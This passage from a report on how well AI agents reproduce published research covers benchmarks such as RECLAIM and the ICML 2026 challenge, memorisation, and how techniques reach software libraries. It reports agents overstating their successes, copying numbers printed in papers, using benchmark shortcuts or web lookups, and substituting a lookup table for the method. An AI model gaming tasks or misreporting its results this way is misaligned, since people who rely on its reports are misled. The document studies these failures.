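| Rewrote the method without checking it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |
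| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Could not build or install the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Copied a number that came with the released code | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

(The table has 72 successes instead of 73 because one successful run received a different label.)

The most common mistake was to rewrite a method and never test the new code against anything in the paper. More than half of these cases were in the Reimplement tier. The agent would write and run plausible code, but a small error in the method could go unnoticed until the final number came out wrong. When successful agents had to rebuild a component, they checked it against a figure in the paper before using GPU time on the full experiment.

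In most successful runs, the agent rewrote very little. It used the authors' main script in 58 of the 73 successful runs (79%), compared with 160 of the 299 failed runs (54%). Using the script may not have caused the success, since authors with a good script may also have written a clearer paper.

The 76 runs in which the agent followed the method but got a number outside the tolerance are harder to interpret. Salunkhe and colleagues did not have people reproduce the same papers on the same machines, so they can't separate the agent's mistakes from the effects of random seeds and different hardware. Some of the papers' numbers may also be wrong.

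Other failures occurred because the test machines had a type of processor that some software packages don't support. This caused five of MiniMax's eight installation failures in the Run tier. DeepSeek met the same problem. On one paper it rebuilt the missing package from source, and when the paper's scoring program ran out of memory, it rewrote the program and checked the new version against the original. On another paper it used a substitute package without testing it, and the grader disqualified the result.

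For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper, so an agent could run the model exactly as the files described and still measure the wrong thing.

Agents rarely failed for lack of GPU time. Failed attempts used 29% of their allowance on average. On the papers with a 96-hour allowance, the agents used only 6% of it and succeeded once in 48 attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that these papers are harder mainly because they more often require a full training run, while papers with smaller allowances often only require testing a finished model.

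In an attempt to reproduce the paper FairImagen, for example, MiniMax's agent was generating pictures of people in different jobs and counting how many showed men and how many showed women. After 97 rounds, it had used 2.9 of its 8 GPU-hours and had data for 17 of the 30 jobs. It noted that it needed to "be efficient" and write its report.

The agents' own reports were a poor guide to success here too. In the 359 runs where the agent gave a readable verdict, it reported a reproduction 128 times. The grader confirmed only 73 in total. MiniMax reported 43 reproductions and the grader confirmed 10, while DeepSeek underreported, with 19 reported and 27 confirmed.

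### What stronger models would change

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. The models they tested were very cheap. DeepSeek's runs cost a total of $15 for text processing, plus $1,338 for GPUs, and the average run across all agents cost $12. RECLAIM is therefore good evidence of what inexpensive models can do in a simple harness, but it does not measure what the best agents could do in September 2026.

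The best agents would probably do better, for three reasons. One of the four models in RECLAIM, Qwen3.6-27B, did worse on Replica than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 before Falck and colleagues trained it to become Faraday. The harness may also have limited some models' performance, as CORE-Agent limited GPT-5.4's. Within RECLAIM, the two strongest agents were less likely than the two weakest to rewrite a method without checking it.

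It is harder to say how much better the strongest models would do. Stronger agents in RECLAIM measured the wrong released model or file about as often as weaker ones, and some results may be impossible to reproduce because the paper or its code is wrong. The 15% for papers without code is probably a low estimate for the strongest models. Having the paper's code probably helps them too, but RECLAIM can't show whether it helps them as much.

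### A contest to reproduce a conference

The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge was much bigger and much less controlled, with 1,221 people having agents test 2,226 papers. It ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Abid reports that the participants published 6,816 logbooks, which are public web pages that each record an agent's commands, results and conclusions.

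The agent starts a logbook by giving a script from Hugging Face a list of the paper's main claims, and the script creates a page for each one. A claim can be a number, a comparison between methods or a mathematical statement. Because the claims are treated separately, a paper can get partial credit when some of them hold and others fail or are too expensive to test.

Abid counts 35,908 extracted claims, or 16 per paper, but the leading participants' logbooks covered only five or six claims each. The total probably includes duplicates or claims from papers that nobody attempted, so it is not a sound basis for a success rate.

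An automated judge read each logbook and gave a verdict on each claim. Salunkhe and colleagues report that it was instructed to treat the agent's own assessment as untrusted. Under the scoring rules from Hugging Face (2026), participants earned 2 points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, 1 point for a "toy" test on a much smaller scale, and nothing otherwise. They could revise a logbook until the deadline, but could score only once per paper.

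The rules allowed some substitutions that RECLAIM would not. If a paper used an expensive commercial model that was not the subject of the research, the agent could use a similar open model, and the result still counted as a full reproduction. This made more papers affordable to test, but a claim could be verified without matching the paper's exact number.

ProCreations, who came second on the provisional leaderboard, produced 352 logbooks in 19 days, or about 19 a day. The judge marked 1,614 of the claims in them as verified, 267 as falsified, 43 as toy tests and 18 as inconclusive, for 3,805 points. The leader produced 363 logbooks and scored 58 more points. Nobody could have closely supervised that many experiments, so these results mostly reflect what the agents did on their own.

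A toy test could be very small. JIghomena's logbook, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, covers a paper about when training makes language models deceptive. The agent gave five maths problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved two. The logbook includes an estimate that this was worth two points for toy tests, though the problems hardly tested the paper's argument.

### Verified, falsified, and sometimes both

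The judge found at least one claim verified for 51% of the papers in the challenge, and every claim verified for 266 papers (12%), according to Abid. For 23% of papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Many other claims remained unresolved, often because the authors had not released something the agent needed or the agent had tested too small a version.

A separate check of papers from the same conference by SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, found a similarly low rate of complete success, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). SAI examined the 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks, the top 0.7% of submissions, and completed full tests of 105. It reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only 8 of them, and more than 40% in 34. Common causes of failure were code that would not run, missing files and broken dependencies. Huxiu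 puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of these papers at about $8,900, compared with the $20 of credit that some challenge participants received.

Falsifying a claim sometimes took almost no computing. In *Falsification logbook*, ProCreations reported all six claims false for a paper on how well language models reason about relations, after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own tables. The paper gave a 45% fall in performance as one measure of difficulty rose from 3 to 9, but its data showed a 35% fall. Such a correction is useful, but it doesn't show whether anyone could rebuild the method.

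In *Reproduction logbook*, ProCreations verified five claims from a paper on training language models to reason and falsified a sixth. The sixth claim, that rewarding a model's intermediate steps both discouraged shortcuts and improved its reasoning, was half right. In the released data for the hardest problems, the rate of shortcuts fell from 0.46 to 0.38 or 0.25, depending on the reward. But the model's success rate with 128 attempts at each problem also fell, from 0.43 to 0.03 or less.

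Abid reports that independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. The judge marked 405 claims in the contest's public data both verified and falsified, according to a reply to a post by ProCreations, a participant. Of the 267 claims that ProCreations falsified, another participant's agent had verified 142.

One of these conflicts was over a mathematical result claimed to hold for values of a quantity, α, up to and including 2/3. ProCreations's agent tested α = 2/3 in 60 variants and found that the result failed. Another participant's agent tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5, in three variants. It also saw a failure at 0.66, but attributed this to slow convergence and concluded that the result held. The judge, a language model called GLM-5.2, accepted both logbooks because each had evidence for its conclusion. ProCreations's test was better because it used the claim's exact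 upper limit. A "verified" verdict in this contest therefore means that one logbook contained reasonable evidence for the claim, and another may contain better evidence against it.

Some of the falsifications exposed real errors. Abid describes a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code trained the model towards a different objective from the one in its mathematics. In another case, padding tokens, the filler that makes inputs the same length, had distorted the evaluation. Another claim seemed to hold in short experiments, but longer ones produced counterexamples. Several authors confirmed the problems and began correcting their papers.

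Other falsifications were wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers rechecked every falsification, and Abid says that such reviews disproved some. An agent can make a mistake in its own code, choose an unsuitable test or misread what the authors meant. Abid concludes that people still need to check agents' assumptions, especially when a result depends on long experiments or qualitative judgement.

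### Why the success rates differ

The near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench, the 15% to 41% in RECLAIM and the 51% in the ICML challenge are answers to quite different questions:

| | CORE-Bench 1.1 | RECLAIM | ICML 2026 challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' code | Always available and known to run | Available for two tiers out of three | Available for some papers |
| What counts as success | Correct answers about the code's output | One exact result, within a tolerance | A judge accepts the evidence on a claim |
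| Attempts | One per agent | One per agent | About three logbooks per paper, with revisions |
| Human help | None | None | As much as the participant wanted |
| Success rate | Up to 100% | Best agents: 41%, 27% and 15% by tier | At least one claim: 51%; every claim: 12% |

Released code explains part of the difference. In RECLAIM, with other conditions the same, DeepSeek did more than three times as well with code, data and weights as without code. But released code can't explain why agents solved nearly everything in CORE-Bench and at most 41% of RECLAIM's Run tier. CORE-Bench includes only code that works and checks answers against that code's output. In RECLAIM, the code may be incomplete, and even if it runs, its output may not match the paper. The top agents on CORE-Bench also used stronger models.

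The definition of success matters at least as much. In the ICML challenge, a paper was about four times as likely to have one verified claim as to have all of its claims verified. In RECLAIM's Retrain tier, counting partial results would raise DeepSeek's success rate from 27% to 67%. So the same kind of performance could be reported as agents reproducing half of a conference's papers or as agents usually failing.

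Repeated attempts also raise the rate. With a 15% chance of reproducing a result on each attempt, three independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because they all face the same missing details in the paper, but different agents can guess those details differently, and one may guess right. More attempts also produce more false verdicts, which is partly why so many claims in the challenge ended up both verified and falsified.

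The effect of human help is the hardest to estimate. Participants in the challenge chose which papers to try, and they could correct the agent and decide when to stop. They didn't have to publish a full record of the agent's session, so the results don't show how often people stepped in. The leaders' output suggests that some of them rarely did. Hugging Face offered a separate prize for the best reproduction with a person involved.

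Like the challenge participants, a developer who wants to use a new method can pick a promising paper, try several agents and help them when they get stuck. RECLAIM's rates for a single unassisted attempt therefore understate the chance of eventually getting a method to work. But the developer needs the method to perform as the paper reported, which is closer to RECLAIM's standard than to the challenge's. The developer also can't rely on the agent to tell them when it does.

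## Is the model working from the paper, or from memory?

Most of the papers in these tests had been public for months or years before an agent tried to reproduce them. The agent may have worked from the text, but it may also have remembered the authors' code from its training data, or found the answer in a file or on a website. An agent can't rely on memory when someone wants to use a method published last week, and copying an answer doesn't produce a working method. A test score is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent can reproduce new research unless we know how it got the score.

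Agents also use general knowledge, such as how to train a neural network and which settings usually work. They learned this from their training data too, but unlike memory of one paper's code, it carries over to new papers. Much of the difficulty is telling the two apart.

### How a test ages

PaperBench's papers come from ICML 2024, held that July. Suppose one of them appeared online in February 2024 and its code came out in July. A model whose training data ends in late 2023 can't have seen either. A model whose training data runs to August 2025 may have seen the paper, the code, and a year of blog posts and reimplementations by other people. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) gives August 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Models trained on data from 2026 may also have seen discussions of PaperBench itself, which came out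 in April 2025. So even with the same papers and rubrics, a high score from a newer model is weaker evidence that it can build a method from a description.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) still list PaperBench as free of likely contamination. For their own benchmark, they chose 2025 conference papers that probably came out after the training cutoffs of the models then in wide use. But those conferences had all taken place by early August 2025, so newer models may have seen these papers too. RECLAIM has the same problem with its NeurIPS 2025 papers. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that every agent they tested came out after the papers and may have trained on the released code.

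### How much code do models remember?

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, from November 2026, tests coding agents on changes to existing code repositories. It measures memorization directly by checking how often a model can write out the original programmers' changes almost word for word. Claude Opus 5.5 did this for 19.2% of the changes, Claude Fable 5 for 15.1%, and Claude Opus 5 for 14.1% of those it agreed to attempt. The older Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 4.9%.

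The GPT, GLM and Kimi models had match rates from 1.7% to 9.7%. Their rates were similar, from 1.5% to 9.0%, on code that programmers wrote for the same repositories after the models' training cutoffs. The models can't have memorised that later code, so a match rate of a few per cent may only mean that some code is easy to predict.

Remembering a repository did not clearly help. None of the models that had memorised ten or more repositories passed measurably more of the tasks from those repositories. This doesn't rule out a small benefit, and memory could matter more when an agent has to rebuild a whole method. But it does show that a model can have seen the code and still succeed for other reasons.

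### Papers from before and after the cutoff

If agents depend on memory, they should do worse on papers that came out after their training data ends. Kohler and colleagues tested this on social science papers by having agents write the analysis code from scratch. The agents received the original data, a description of the methods and the paper's results tables with the numbers blanked out. They never saw the paper or its original code.

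The main experiment used 48 papers whose results other researchers had already confirmed. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness, got the direction of the effect right for 91% of the estimates it produced; always guessing a positive effect would have been right 68% of the time. More than 80% of its estimates fell within the original 95% confidence interval. The agent is unlikely to have copied remembered code directly, since it wrote in Python, which none of the original authors had used as their main language.

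Kohler and colleagues compared models' performance on five papers that the *Economic Journal* published before August 2025 and five that it published afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did slightly better on the newer papers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ten papers are too few to detect anything but a large effect.

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, made a similar comparison in a larger study of 221 tasks from 54 papers. Their agents had the original code, so this was a rerun. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, solved 93.3% of the tasks from papers published before its cutoff and 96.2% of those from later papers. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.9% and 62.5%.

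These comparisons depend on knowing each model's training cutoff, and the two studies use different dates. Kohler and colleagues give August 2025 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues use April 2025 for Claude and May 2024 for Codex. If August 2025 is right for Codex, some of the papers that Alizadeh and colleagues count as new to it were public more than a year before its training data ended.

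Publication dates can also mislead, because researchers often circulate a paper long before a journal publishes it. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their analysis with preprint dates and found a similar pattern.

### Can the agent name the study?

Alizadeh and colleagues also removed titles, authors and other identifying details from the code and data, and asked the agents which study they came from. Claude gave the exact title for 18.5% of the papers and the right authors for 20.4%. It got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for 11.1%, or six papers. For nearly every paper, Codex answered "unknown" for the authors, journal and year. It never got all four details right, but it still solved 62% of the tasks.

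So an agent can rerun a study without recognising it. The test is weaker evidence about whether the model remembers the code, since a model might continue familiar code correctly without being able to say who wrote it.

Removing the papers' titles and authors did lower scores on another test, CORE-Bench. Claude and Codex both solved every task from its 28 social-science papers when they could see those details. Without them, Claude solved 88.9% of the tasks and Codex 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the original test partly measures how well agents retrieve or infer an answer once they know which paper it comes from.

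That is plausible, but much of the drop in Codex's score came from runs in which it could not get the code to work. These rose from none to 16.7% of tasks. When Codex had the paper's name, it may have been able to supply an answer even when the code failed, or the name may have helped it understand the files. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

### Answers in the paper, the files and online

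An agent may be able to find an answer in the paper without having to remember it. Kohler and colleagues blanked out the results because agents in early versions of their system often copied them. Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) removed the figures and hid the relevant values in 20 astrophysics papers for *ReplicationBench*, and Falck and colleagues blanked out the target figure in Replica. This stops an agent from copying the answer from the paper, but a model that saw the complete paper in training may still remember it.

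Ten of the tasks in Alizadeh and colleagues' study were impossible because the necessary data or code was missing, and the correct response was to say so. Claude and Codex always did this when they had only the available data and code. When they also had the paper, Claude's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because they tended to report the number printed in the paper.

Nadgir and colleagues found shortcuts in 20 CORE-Bench tasks. For most of these, the answer was already in a saved result or a finished document that came with the code. One task asked how many counter-arguments about methods a study's defenders had made. An agent could get the answer by counting rows in a spreadsheet. Another asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a standard order.

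These shortcuts were hard to notice while agents were weak, because most got stuck installing software and never reached them. The best agents still scored close to 100% on the repaired version, so they didn't need the shortcuts.

Agents also look for answers online. In the repaired version of the benchmark, one GPT-5.4 agent found its data folder empty because of a broken link. It searched the web for the paper's reported results instead of fixing the link, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. The grader marked it wrong, but would have given full credit if the agent had found the right number.

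The only way to find such cases is to read the record of what the agent did. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated how many records a reviewer needs to read. If 5% of runs contain a flaw and the reviewer notices 80% of flaws, the chance of noticing one in any given run is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the chance of noticing none in 75 runs is 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. So if a reviewer reads 75 records and finds nothing, the true rate is probably below 5%. Mohl and colleagues used language models to read the records and found real problems in five widely used benchmarks, but the models missed some cases.

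### Papers that never had public code

A model can't have memorised code that the authors never released, so the 13 successes in RECLAIM's tier without code are among the best evidence that agents can implement a method by reading about it. A model could still have seen someone else's implementation, but this is less likely for recent papers.

In RECLAIM's other tiers, the agent has the authors' code, so it has little need to remember it. The lower success rate in this tier therefore doesn't mean that memory explains the higher rates in the others, although Salunkhe and colleagues note that a remembered fix for a software problem could still help.

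### A well-known method and a newer one

Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, distinguished between what an agent gets from the paper and what it already knows. They asked agents to rebuild AI tools for biology, giving them either the full paper or only its abstract. The agents also had the training data, a way to measure their progress, and 12 hours on an A10 GPU, but no internet access.

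One of the tools was ProteinMPNN, a widely used method from October 2022 with public code. Given the shape of a protein's backbone, it proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. The score measures how much of the natural protein's sequence it recovers. In the table, 100% is the score of the original tool, and each figure is the average of three attempts:

| Model | Abstract only | Full paper |
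|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% |

Agents that had only the abstract reached about 90% or more of the scores they achieved with the full paper. This ratio understates the paper's contribution, because even a crude tool would recover part of a sequence. Having the full paper raised the average score by 5 to 9 percentage points, but some attempts by the same model differed by at least that much. An abstract is far too short to describe a method in detail, so most of what the agents needed came from what they already knew, or from trying things and measuring the results.

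Muthupandiyan and colleagues checked for memorisation by having a language model search the agents' records for details the agents seemed to recall, and by comparing the agents' code with the original. They found moderate evidence of memorisation, more for some agents than for others, but couldn't tell how much it had helped.

The agents did much worse on RFdiffusion3, which came out in September 2025 and generates new protein structures. With the full paper, Claude Opus 5 averaged 22.8% of the original's score, and Kimi K3 scored zero in all three attempts. Claude's two best attempts reached about 60%, but almost none of their proteins contained a β-sheet, a common structure that appeared in 98 of the original tool's 100 proteins. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but it used a lookup table of known proteins instead of building the method.

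The agents may have struggled with RFdiffusion3 because it is much more complicated than the older method and they had the same 12 hours and one modest GPU for both, so the gap doesn't prove that they remembered the old method and couldn't read the new one. A third tool, for designing molecules, shows that agents can do well without remembered code. Its developers described it in a public paper but never released the code, and all four models matched its score even when they had only the abstract. However, that score is only the share of molecules that are chemically valid, which is easy to optimise, so matching it doesn't show that the agents rebuilt the whole tool.

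### Research questions with no published answer

The surest way to rule out memory is to use unpublished work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this with two NeurIPS 2026 submissions. In this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, an agent gets only the paper's research question and writes its own paper about it. The original authors then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

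One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credit and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from a fix to a bug in the harness. They repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Most of the researchers Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

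The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When other AI models criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same failures, although that agent spent all its money in just over two days.

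This is a small study, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to invent a method and decide whether it was good enough, while an agent reproducing a paper is given the method and the expected result. Their failure therefore doesn't show that agents can't rebuild a new method from its description. Their engineering is more relevant here, because they wrote and ran working experiments on questions whose answers they could neither remember nor look up.

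ResearchGym falls between reproduction and a shadow evaluation. It gives the agent a published paper's data, scoring code and older methods for comparison, but withholds the paper's method. An agent using GPT-5 beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 attempts, although that attempt also beat the paper's result. If the agent had remembered the published methods and been able to use them, it should have succeeded more often.

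### How much of the success is reading?

No study gives an overall percentage for how much of the agents' success comes from memory of particular papers, but the evidence suggests it is a minority. In the social sciences, agents did about as well on papers published after their assumed training cutoffs as on earlier ones, and they could rarely identify the studies they reran. The best agents on CORE-Bench didn't depend on its shortcuts. But these results mostly concern reruns or standard statistical methods, and a new AI method is less familiar to an agent.

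The evidence is thinner for reimplementing AI methods. Qwen's 93% on the code-only version of PaperBench is the score most open to doubt, because the model may have trained on the code that the test withholds. RECLAIM's 15% for papers without code is much less likely to have that problem, but it comes from cheap models. The difference between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of memory, because the tests also grade different things.

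General knowledge probably contributes more than memory of any one paper, as the abstract-only results for ProteinMPNN suggest. It helps with most new research because a typical paper changes one or two parts of a familiar system, and an agent can fill in the rest. It helps less when the new part is the difficult one, and an agent that relies on habit may build the usual version and miss what the paper changed.

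A better test would give a strong agent an unpublished paper, including the full method, and ask it to reproduce the results before the paper or code goes online. None of these studies did that, although Kirgis and colleagues had most of what they needed for it. They had two unpublished papers, authors willing to check the work, and agents that could run the experiments.

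## How long do published techniques take to reach software libraries and products?

Five well-known AI techniques published between 2021 and 2024 took two to twenty months to reach a widely used software library. Coding difficulty explains little of the difference. The slowest came with its authors' own code, and one of the easier ones to program took almost a year.

### The five techniques

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task, which normally changes all of its parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computing resources this takes by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, but a LoRA correction of rank 8 needs only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 trainable numbers.

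Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to the others in its input. Standard software used to spend much of its time on this step moving intermediate results in and out of a GPU's large but slow memory. In *FlashAttention* (2022), Dao, Fu and colleagues split the calculation into blocks that fit in the GPU's small, fast memory. This gives the same result and made training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, three times as fast.

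Speculative decoding makes a large language model generate text faster. The model normally needs a full pass through its network for every token. With speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, using a rule that leaves the probabilities of the final text unchanged. If the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, each pass of the large model produces about 3.4 tokens on average (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴) instead of one.

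Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. The usual method at the time first trained a separate model to predict people's preferences, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with high scores. DPO skips both steps and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the original model.

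*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train a model on mathematics. As in Faraday's training, the model answers each question several times and learns from the answers that beat the group's average. Suppose one of four answers is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. GRPO uses less memory than the older method, PPO, because it doesn't train a second network to estimate how well an answer should score.

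### From paper to library

The lags in this table run from the first version on arXiv. The last column lists early documented uses, which are not necessarily the first.

| Technique | Paper | Widely used library | Early documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 17 June 2021 | PEFT, February 2023 (20 months) | No clear first date |
| FlashAttention | 27 May 2022 | PyTorch 2.0, March 2023 (9½ months) | Meta's LLaMA, February 2023 (9 months) |
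| Speculative decoding | 30 November 2022 | Transformers, May 2023 (5 months) | Google Search, disclosed December 2024 (24 months) |
| DPO | 29 May 2023 | TRL, August 2023 (2 months) | Zephyr-7B, October 2023 (5 months) |
| GRPO | 5 February 2024 | TRL, January 2025 (12 months) | Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024 (7 months) |

PyTorch is the software most researchers use to build neural networks. PEFT, Transformers and TRL are Hugging Face libraries for fine-tuning, running and training language models.

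The first outside implementation is harder to date because people can keep their code private. The table gives only the latest possible date for it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen team reported using GRPO in September 2024, so someone outside DeepSeek must have had working code by then.

The release of code does not explain why some techniques reached libraries sooner than others. LoRA, FlashAttention and DPO all had code from their authors, and they took 20, 9½ and 2 months to reach a library. Google published speculative decoding without code, and DeepSeek released its mathematics model without its training code. Those methods took 5 and 12 months. A modest effect of releasing code could easily go unnoticed in five cases, but having code available was not enough to get LoRA adopted quickly.

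LoRA's delay probably had more to do with demand. The method is most valuable to someone who has a very large model and can't afford to fine-tune it in full. In June 2021 few people outside the big laboratories had such a model, because GPT-3's weights were not public and open-weight models of that size did not come until 2022. Hugging Face also had no dedicated library for such methods until it launched PEFT in February 2023, so the 20 months partly reflect how long it took to build a suitable library. Hu and colleagues had offered their own PyTorch package from the start.

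Whether a technique needs a new training run doesn't reliably predict how quickly it reaches a library either. FlashAttention and speculative decoding work on an existing model, so a developer can switch them on, check that the output is still right and measure the gain in speed within minutes. Both reached a library in under ten months. DPO requires training, but it reached one sooner than either. Many developers were already training on preference data and found the reinforcement-learning stage slow and unstable, and they could replace that stage with DPO using the same data. Mistral, a French AI company, used DPO for the chat version of its Mixtral model in December 2023, just over six months after the paper.

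The product dates are less reliable than the library dates. Google disclosed in December 2024 that speculative decoding helped to run its AI search summaries, but it did not say when it started using the technique. Google was also using its own method, so the 24 months do not measure how long the technique took to spread. LLaMA used only the part of FlashAttention that calculates how to adjust the weights during training. Apple described using LoRA in the models on its phones in June 2024, three years after the paper, but other companies had almost certainly used it by then.

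### Why GRPO took a year

GRPO is a useful test of whether programming was the obstacle, because most other explanations for a slow start don't apply. Researchers had noticed the GRPO paper, *DeepSeekMath*, which was the top paper of the day on Hugging Face's website in February 2024. The method was also easy to code, because it removes a component from PPO, which TRL already offered, and closely resembles REINFORCE, an algorithm from the early 1990s.

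TRL first released a GRPO trainer on 30 January 2025, ten days after the release of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made the method famous. The description of GRPO had been public for 50 weeks before R1 came out, but almost nobody outside China seems to have given it much attention in that time.

So the programming took days, or at most a few weeks if someone had started early. The rest of the year-long delay occurred because developers had no strong reason to choose GRPO over the methods they were using. *DeepSeekMath* reported good results for a fairly small model on mathematics, and much of the credit went to its training data. Nobody had yet shown that GRPO could produce one of the best reasoning models.

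A coding agent in 2024 could have written a GRPO trainer on request, but it would not have given people a reason to want one. Easier implementation might still have let more people try the method before they knew it was worthwhile. They would also have needed a capable model to start from, questions with checkable answers, and enough GPUs to generate many answers to each question.

### TurboQuant: two days or eleven months

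On 24 March 2026 Google Research published a blog post about TurboQuant, a method for reducing the memory a language model needs while it generates text. The model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token so far, and for long texts this store (the KV cache) can fill a GPU. TurboQuant keeps each number in about 3 bits instead of the usual 16. It first applies a random rotation to each list so that the numbers follow a known distribution and one set of rounding levels works for all of them. According to The Kaitchup's *TurboQuant*, this makes the method attractive for live use because nobody has to train or calibrate anything for a particular model.

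West's *Google Dropped TurboQuant Two Weeks Ago. The Community Already Made It Usable* reports that someone outside Google had a working version of TurboQuant within 48 hours. By 7 April there were five independent implementations, although Google had released no code.

The TurboQuant paper appeared on arXiv in April 2025, although West dates it to March 2026. The first outside implementation came two days after the blog post and about eleven months after the paper. The count could start even earlier, because the inventors of EDEN, a 2021 compression method, argue that TurboQuant is a restricted and less accurate version of their work.

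As with GRPO, TurboQuant was public for most of a year and then spread within days once a well-known organisation drew attention to it. West presents it as a faster case of a familiar pattern in which outsiders implement a method before its authors release code. West's earlier examples are LoRA and FlashAttention, but these are poor examples because both teams released code themselves.

The early versions of TurboQuant also varied in quality. The first one's developers reported that its compressed cache preserved 99.5% of the model's attention pattern, then found a bug that had inflated the figure. After the fix, 3-bit compression of the keys spoiled the model's writing in some settings. Another version, written in C and C++, matched the paper's rounding error to within 1%. According to the notes for *mlx turboquant*, a version for Apple computers, the model still handles ordinary writing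 but can no longer retrieve an exact fact from the compressed part of a long text. A different developer's version for the same computers passed all six retrieval tests at every level of compression. All of these projects had running code within weeks, but not all of them reproduced the paper's result.

*TurboQuant*, a developer's account on the website dejan.ai, describes what takes time in such a project. The developer built the method in one session for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on a single consumer GPU. The account describes five mistakes, two of which concerned the method itself. The paper describes two variants, and the developer first used the one that needs special attention software, which made the model produce garbage. The developer also coded the rotation so inefficiently that the model never finished a 20-token reply. The other three mistakes involved the surrounding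 software, such as loading Gemma with the wrong commands.

The finished version produced exactly the same text as the uncompressed model on three short prompts, at the same speed and with less memory. It sped up the step that compares tokens by about 1.2 times. Google reported a speedup of up to 8 times for that step, but on a much more powerful GPU and compared with 32-bit numbers. The developer attributed the difference to hardware-specific programming that can't be done in a single session.

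Getting the method accepted into a common library took longer than writing the code. On 7 April, neither llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, nor vLLM, which many companies use to serve models to customers, had accepted a version. The contributor elusznik proposed adding the method to llama.cpp in *ggml : add CPU TurboQuant KV cache types (TBQ3_0 / TBQ4_0)*, and cut the first version down to two formats that run on ordinary processors. Ten days after elusznik marked the proposal ready, it was still waiting for a review.

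Engineers at the GPU maker AMD changed much of TurboQuant when they later prepared it for production use in vLLM. They dropped the paper's one-bit correction, used ordinary rounding for the values, and recommended leaving the first and last layers of some models uncompressed. They also chose a different kind of rotation because it was faster and more accurate. An independent developer had already reached some of the same conclusions in experiments with an outside version called TurboQuant+. A method may therefore differ from the published version by the time it is ready for customers, so reproducing the paper exactly is only part of the work.

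### Did coding agents write these versions?

There is little dated, first-hand evidence that agents did the early work. The clearest record is a set of proposed code changes, *ggml* (2026). After a user asked for them in a chat, GitHub's Copilot agent began adapting an existing TurboQuant implementation for AMD's GPUs on 16 April 2026, 23 days after Google's blog post. Because the agent was working from someone else's code, this case shows that agents can help a method spread to other hardware, but not that they can build it from a paper.

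Claude had a larger role according to a second-hand account, in which the developer of TurboQuant+ used it to write the C and GPU code and had a working version 36 hours after publication. At one point the developer noticed that the program had silently switched from the GPU to the main processor. If the account is right, an expert and an agent together did in a day and a half what might have taken an expert alone weeks, but there is no record of the session to show how they divided the work.

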